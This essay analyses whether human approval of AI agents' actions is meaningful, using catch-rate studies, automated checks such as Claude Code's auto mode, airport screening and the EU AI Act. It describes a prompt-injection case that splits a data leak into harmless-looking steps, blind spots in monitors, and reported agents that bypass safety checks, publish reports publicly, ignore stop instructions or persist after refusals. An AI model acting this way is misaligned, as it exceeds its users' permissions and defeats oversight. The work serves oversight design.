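Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, varied what reviewers could see. Each of 80 volunteers judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, and many of the unsafe ones looked harmless to anyone who didn't know what the agent had done earlier. Reviewers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when they saw an ordinary prompt, but 24.2% when the screen repeated the user's original instructions and summarized the action's consequences.

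| Study | Share of requests that were bad | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 50% | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 59.6% |
| Wauters, browser game | 34% | About 66% |
| Hossain and colleagues, summary of consequences | 50% | 75.8% |

The lowest catch rate comes from the only study in which bad requests were rare. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because the testers in that study were also the only participants who were busy with another task and didn't know that their approvals mattered. But real users are in the same position, so the higher catch rates are better evidence of how many bad requests people can catch than of how many they do catch at work.

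The two results from Hossain and colleagues show that better information reduced unsafe approvals even when the share of bad requests stayed the same. Most of the reduction came from showing reviewers more facts. A plain chronological log with the same facts as the summary lowered unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the summary's further advantage could be due to chance.

However, the median decision took 33 seconds with the summary and 16 with the ordinary prompt, and reviewers refused 14% of the safe requests with the summary instead of 8%. At 100 requests a day, the extra 17 seconds would add nearly half an hour of reading.

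Feedback may help too. After the first round of their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. Every participant got the feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, compared with 17% for beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

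## What would keep human approval of AI agents meaningful

Shareholders and people who supervise AI agents both approve almost everything, but only partly for the same reasons. The remedies that make sense depend on which reasons apply.

### Which causes carry over

Someone who answers an agent's prompts alone always decides the outcome, so they don't have the small shareholder's excuse for not reading, but reading still takes time. Suppose again that one request in 1,000 is harmful and a proper check takes 30 seconds. If the user's time is worth $60 an hour, each check costs 50 cents. Even if a proper check always finds the problem, checking every request is worthwhile only if a harmful one would do more than $500 of damage on average.

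The approver may also bear only part of the loss from a bad approval. A programmer who lets an agent delete a customer database might lose their job, but the employer and its customers lose more. The programmer therefore has too little reason to read requests carefully, like a shareholder with 1% of the stock who would pay for all of the research and get only 1% of the benefit.

Fatigue carries over and is probably worse for the user, who has seconds for each decision instead of weeks.

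An automated check, such as the one in Claude Code's auto mode, works much like a proxy adviser. It screens requests that no single user would find worth reading, and everyone who uses it shares its cost and its mistakes. If 1,000 users each overlook different dangerous commands, the damage is scattered, but if they all rely on one check, an attacker who finds a blind spot in it can exploit all of them.

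One such blind spot in Anthropic's check is that it tends to treat a vague instruction as consent. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Rewriting the check's instructions didn't fix this without making the check worse overall.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with 128 ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. The scenarios were meant to be hard, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary work. But many of the risky changes never reached the check, because auto mode lets the agent edit files in the project folder without checking those edits.

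Shareholders can choose an adviser that management didn't create, but Claude Code's check runs on another Claude model, which may share some of the agent's blind spots.

Agents also control how they word, combine and time their requests, as management does, and they can mislead without intending to. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, although approving it authorizes whatever code the file contains. In a similar case from Wauters's article, a standard build command runs instructions from a settings file that the agent could have edited without asking.

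Companies can get an unpopular term approved by bundling it with a popular one. Agents can create the opposite problem by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking steps. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note then lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report. When the agent asks to send the report to the auditor, nothing in the request reveals the problem, because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

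### Whether refusal deters an agent

The UK evidence suggests that a required shareholder vote can restrain managers even if they never lose one. Managers can foresee a refusal, and they could lose the deal and damage their reputation if it happened. Human approval would deter AI agents in the same way only if the possibility of refusal changed what they propose.

Within a single task, an agent might avoid actions that the user is likely to refuse, because a refusal would delay the work. The available evidence is about what agents do after a refusal. When Claude Code's check blocks an action, it returns the reason and an instruction to find a safer path and not work around the block. According to Anthropic, Claude usually finds a safer way or asks the user.

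Other evidence is less reassuring. A practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that after being refused several times, the agent carried on with another approach, and it was unclear whether the agent still respected the boundary. Anthropic's examples of behavior that auto mode should block include an agent that failed a safety check before a software release and tried again with an option that skips the check. In another case, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. No person had refused anything in these two cases, but they show that an agent can respond to an obstacle by trying something worse.

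Refusals could also improve future agents if developers used them in training. Training would favor safer actions if approvers refused harmful requests, but it could favor better wording if they refused requests that merely looked harmful. Approvers who approve everything give developers no information about which actions agents should avoid.

Deterrence therefore fails if the approver never refuses, unless someone or something else might object. Among shareholders, a few activist investors can do this. A lone approver needs a substitute, such as colleagues who audit a sample of approved actions, or rules that an approval can't override. Auto mode has some such rules, which Anthropic calls hard denies. For example, its check should never approve sending a company's secrets elsewhere, so a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

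### What catch rates mean over 1,000 requests

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful. The table applies three catch rates from Anthropic's tester study and assumes that nobody refuses a safe request:

| Approver | Catch rate | Harmful requests refused | Harmful requests approved | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0.5 | 9.5 | 99.95% |
| Tester early in a session | 17% | 1.7 | 8.3 | 99.83% |
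| Automated check | 89% | 8.9 | 1.1 | 99.11% |

The tired tester approves almost nine times as many harmful requests as the automated check, but their pass rates differ by less than one percentage point.

The table leaves out false alarms and the time people spend answering prompts. If the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of safe requests, as an earlier version did in Anthropic's March tests, it would stop about four of the 990. People in the study by Hossain and colleagues typically took 16 seconds to answer an ordinary prompt, and at that rate 1,000 answers would take about four and a half hours.

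The table counts all harmful requests equally, though the one that gets through might delete a live database while the nine refused would have damaged only scratch files. It also leaves out any retries after a refusal. Auto mode hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row, so an agent could attempt the same harmful action three times. If the check had an independent 89% chance of blocking each attempt, about 30% of harmful actions would get through, or three of the 10 instead of one. Real attempts wouldn't be fully independent, but a reworded request might well get a different answer.

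Finally, the number of harmful requests could fall below 10 if refusals improve the agent's behavior, or rise above 10 if users trust the check and give the agent riskier work.

The automated check could instead refer suspicious requests to a person rather than block them. The person would then see about 13 requests instead of 1,000, and nine of them would be harmful. Yan tested a similar arrangement, in which an automated reviewer allowed eight of an agent's 18 actions and referred the other 10, including all seven that went beyond the user's instructions. Participants spent 120 seconds on the task and blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, while those who judged every action spent 142 seconds and blocked 59.6%.

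If people confirmed only 53.9% of the check's correct refusals, the number of harmful requests stopped would fall from 8.9 to 4.8. This estimate is pessimistic, since some of the overreach in Yan's study was welcome. The study can't show whether filtering helps when harm is rare, because 39% of the actions were overreaching even without the filter.

Research on visual search gives some reason to expect that people would be readier to refuse harmful requests if those requests made up a larger share of what they review. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to tell a target from other items didn't clearly change. This applies to approving agents' requests only if people review command prompts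 the way they search pictures.

### Fewer and clearer requests

Limiting human approval to a short list of reserved decisions is the remedy closest to company law. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. Rules would block the most dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, and a person would decide the rest.

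Software outside the agent has to enforce the list. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and kept going when she told it to stop.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes which actions some companies still reserve for human review. Engineers at two firms want to approve anything the agent sends to other people, and an engineer at a third checks each action on live systems by hand. These are success stories from Anthropic's own website, so they show what users choose to review but not how well that review works.

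Any such list depends on sorting actions correctly. Yan used an AI model to sort tools by their consequences, then simulated a ban on each category. The bans missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Of 10 tools chosen for being hard to classify, five got different action labels when the model sorted them again. A sorting error can be worse than a careless approval, because nobody sees the request at all.

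Putting one decision in each request would prevent an agent from hiding a deletion in a long chain of commands. It would also let the user accept one part and refuse another, as the SEC's rule on separate votes is meant to let shareholders do. But it would mean more prompts, and so more fatigue. It also wouldn't help with the invoice problem, where each request already contains only one decision. It may be better to make one request for each consequence that matters to the user, such as "this sends your raw invoices to the auditor", however many commands that involves.

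Meaningful approval requires information that doesn't come from the agent. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records what the agent's tools do and which files each new file came from, without relying on the agent's own account. In their experiment, a summary of this kind of evidence more than halved unsafe approvals, while adding only the exact details of the command to an ordinary prompt lowered them from 55.0% to 43.3%.

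Anthropic follows the same principle in its automated check, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations. The company feared that those explanations could sway the check toward a bad decision. In its tests, the check did worse when it also received the agent's messages and tool output.

Better information has limits too. The monitor caught 89.2% of 120 violations when it had complete records. It caught 86.2% of the violations that built up over several steps when it had complete records, and 63.8% when it had partial ones. A confident but wrong summary could also lead people to approve a request they would otherwise have questioned, though the study didn't test this.

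The monitor also worked well without a person. When it blocked actions automatically, the success rate of attacks on one agent fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, while legitimate tasks completed fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120. The attacks were scripted and the agents ran on small models, so these figures may not apply to stronger models. Hossain and colleagues suggest leaving clear violations to the software and asking people about cases where the evidence is incomplete.

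### Delays, reasons and second approvers

Experiments on visual search suggest that a compulsory delay may not make people read requests. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried to help people find rare targets, including forcing slower answers and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also caused more false alarms.

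Delaying the action after approval looks more promising, since people in simple search tasks missed far fewer rare targets when they could take back an answer. Holding an email or a deletion for 30 seconds would let users take back an approval, though it wouldn't help those who don't understand the command.

Requiring a reason for each approval would leave a record for someone to audit. It might also make people think before approving, though there is little direct evidence of this for agent prompts. Writing 1,000 reasons at 10 seconds each would take nearly three hours, and a tired user could paste in the same few words every time.

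A second approver can add protection if the two people make different mistakes. Suppose each catches 17% of harmful requests and either can refuse. If their mistakes are independent, they catch 31% together, with twice the reviewing work. If neither understands a certain kind of command, they may catch no more than one person would.

Research is mixed on whether having two people search for rare targets makes them less likely to miss one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite one study in which it did and another in which it didn't. A second approver can also bring back free-riding, because each person may leave the reading to the other. Adding one is most useful for a few serious decisions, and only if both approvers answer before seeing each other's decision.

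### Planted requests and what airports learned

A company could also test its approvers by occasionally inserting a fake dangerous request. The command would never run, and the approver would learn right away whether their answer was correct. The results would give a direct estimate of the share of dangerous requests the approver catches, which a pass rate does not.

Airports have long done something similar. At many of them, X-ray machines add images of guns, bombs or knives to pictures of passengers' real bags, a system called threat image projection. A screener who spots one learns immediately that it was a test. Under EU rules, screeners who miss too many must retrain and pass an exam before returning to work. In the United States, officers who find less than a target percentage in a month also retrain, according to *Aviation Security*, a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for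 Congress.

Experiments suggest that planted targets can improve detection as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the pictures. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers added planted ones with feedback, and false alarms didn't increase. In a later experiment with 32 people, the share of targets found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

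The improvement didn't spread to other kinds of target. When people searched for both T and O but all the planted targets were one letter, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in the later experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter the researchers planted most often. Planted deletion commands might therefore make users better at spotting deletions but not leaks of private data.

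Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every search made people more likely to answer that nothing was there, presumably because it kept reminding them how rare targets were. Confirming each safe approval could likewise make reviewers more inclined to approve, so it would be better to give feedback only on planted requests.

The airport results also show that test scores can overstate how well people perform in practice. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the planted images. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, they judged 34% unrealistic. Some threats appeared to pass through other objects, and others lay where no terrorist would hide them. The screeners judged 65% of the threats added to loose items in a tray unrealistic,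 but only 8% of those added to bags. The researchers conclude that the scores probably overstate how well screeners detect real threats, though they remain useful for comparing screeners.

By contrast, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure comes from undercover tests, whose results also depend on equipment and procedures, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But the gap is a good reason not to treat a score on planted tests as the catch rate for real attacks.

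Testing programs can also lapse without anyone fixing them. GAO found that some US airports had switched off the planted images for long periods because the software didn't work with new X-ray machines. Nearly 14% of airports reported no results in fiscal year 2013, and the agency in charge had no process for checking whether every airport had reported.

Planted tests also aren't clearly better than a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding them to breast screening didn't improve cancer detection compared with having two people read each scan.

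Planted requests may be easier to make realistic than planted X-ray images, because text has no mismatched edges or colors. They still have to fit the agent's task, or users will recognize them. A more serious risk is that users will start to assume any alarming request is a test. Someone who believes nothing will happen either way may approve a real deletion just to get back to work. A company could reduce this risk by giving failed tests consequences, such as a stricter approval mode, but users might then refuse too many requests.

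### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or help run critical infrastructure, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organizations that use high-risk systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

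Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum uses.

The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The duties depend on what a system is for, so they would usually cover an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that only edits a programmer's files.

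The article requires effective oversight but sets no minimum catch rate. A provider could supply a stop button, clear instructions and a warning about automation bias, and the overseer might still approve everything. The warning may do little, since developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues knew the risks and still approved actions without close review. Results from planted tests would be better evidence that the oversight works.

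### Dropping approval, and who takes the blame

If the approver catches almost nothing, the simplest remedy is to stop asking for approval. The prompts take time, and they can make people feel protected when they aren't. Yan found that participants reported feeling a similarly high level of control under all three permission systems, although one of them let through clearly more overreach than requiring approval for every action did.

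The case for dropping prompts is strongest when users can easily undo the action, or when the agent works in a sandbox, where it can't affect anything important. It is also strong for routine commands that an automated check screens far better than people do. In Anthropic's tester study, adding the testers' refusals to the automated check raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The case for removing approval prompts is weaker for rare, irreversible actions, because some users read the prompts carefully and a person may have information the software lacks. Removing a prompt also removes any deterrence it provided, though an approver who never refused provided none.

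Useless approval prompts may persist because they protect somebody other than the user. If an agent deletes a database after the user clicked "allow", the record shows that the user authorized it, and the agent's maker or the user's employer can blame the user. Under the *Corwin* rule, shareholders' approval of a merger can similarly protect directors from a lawsuit over how they handled the sale.

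A reasonable argument for holding the approver responsible is that somebody has to answer for what an agent does, and people who expect to be blamed have more reason to read what they approve. An engineer who spoke to Vorwerck about checking an agent's riskiest work by hand accepted that responsibility, saying, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens."

That engineer had chosen which actions to review and had the time and skill to review them. An employee who must answer hundreds of unclear prompts to meet a deadline has much less control. The agent's maker may also know from its own tests that people approve most dangerous commands, which makes it hard to argue that a click shows informed consent.

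*Corwin* protects directors only if the shareholders' vote was fully informed and uncoerced. A similar condition would be fair for approvals of AI agents' requests. An approval would shift blame to the user only if the prompt made the consequence clear and the user had enough time, knowledge and authority to refuse.
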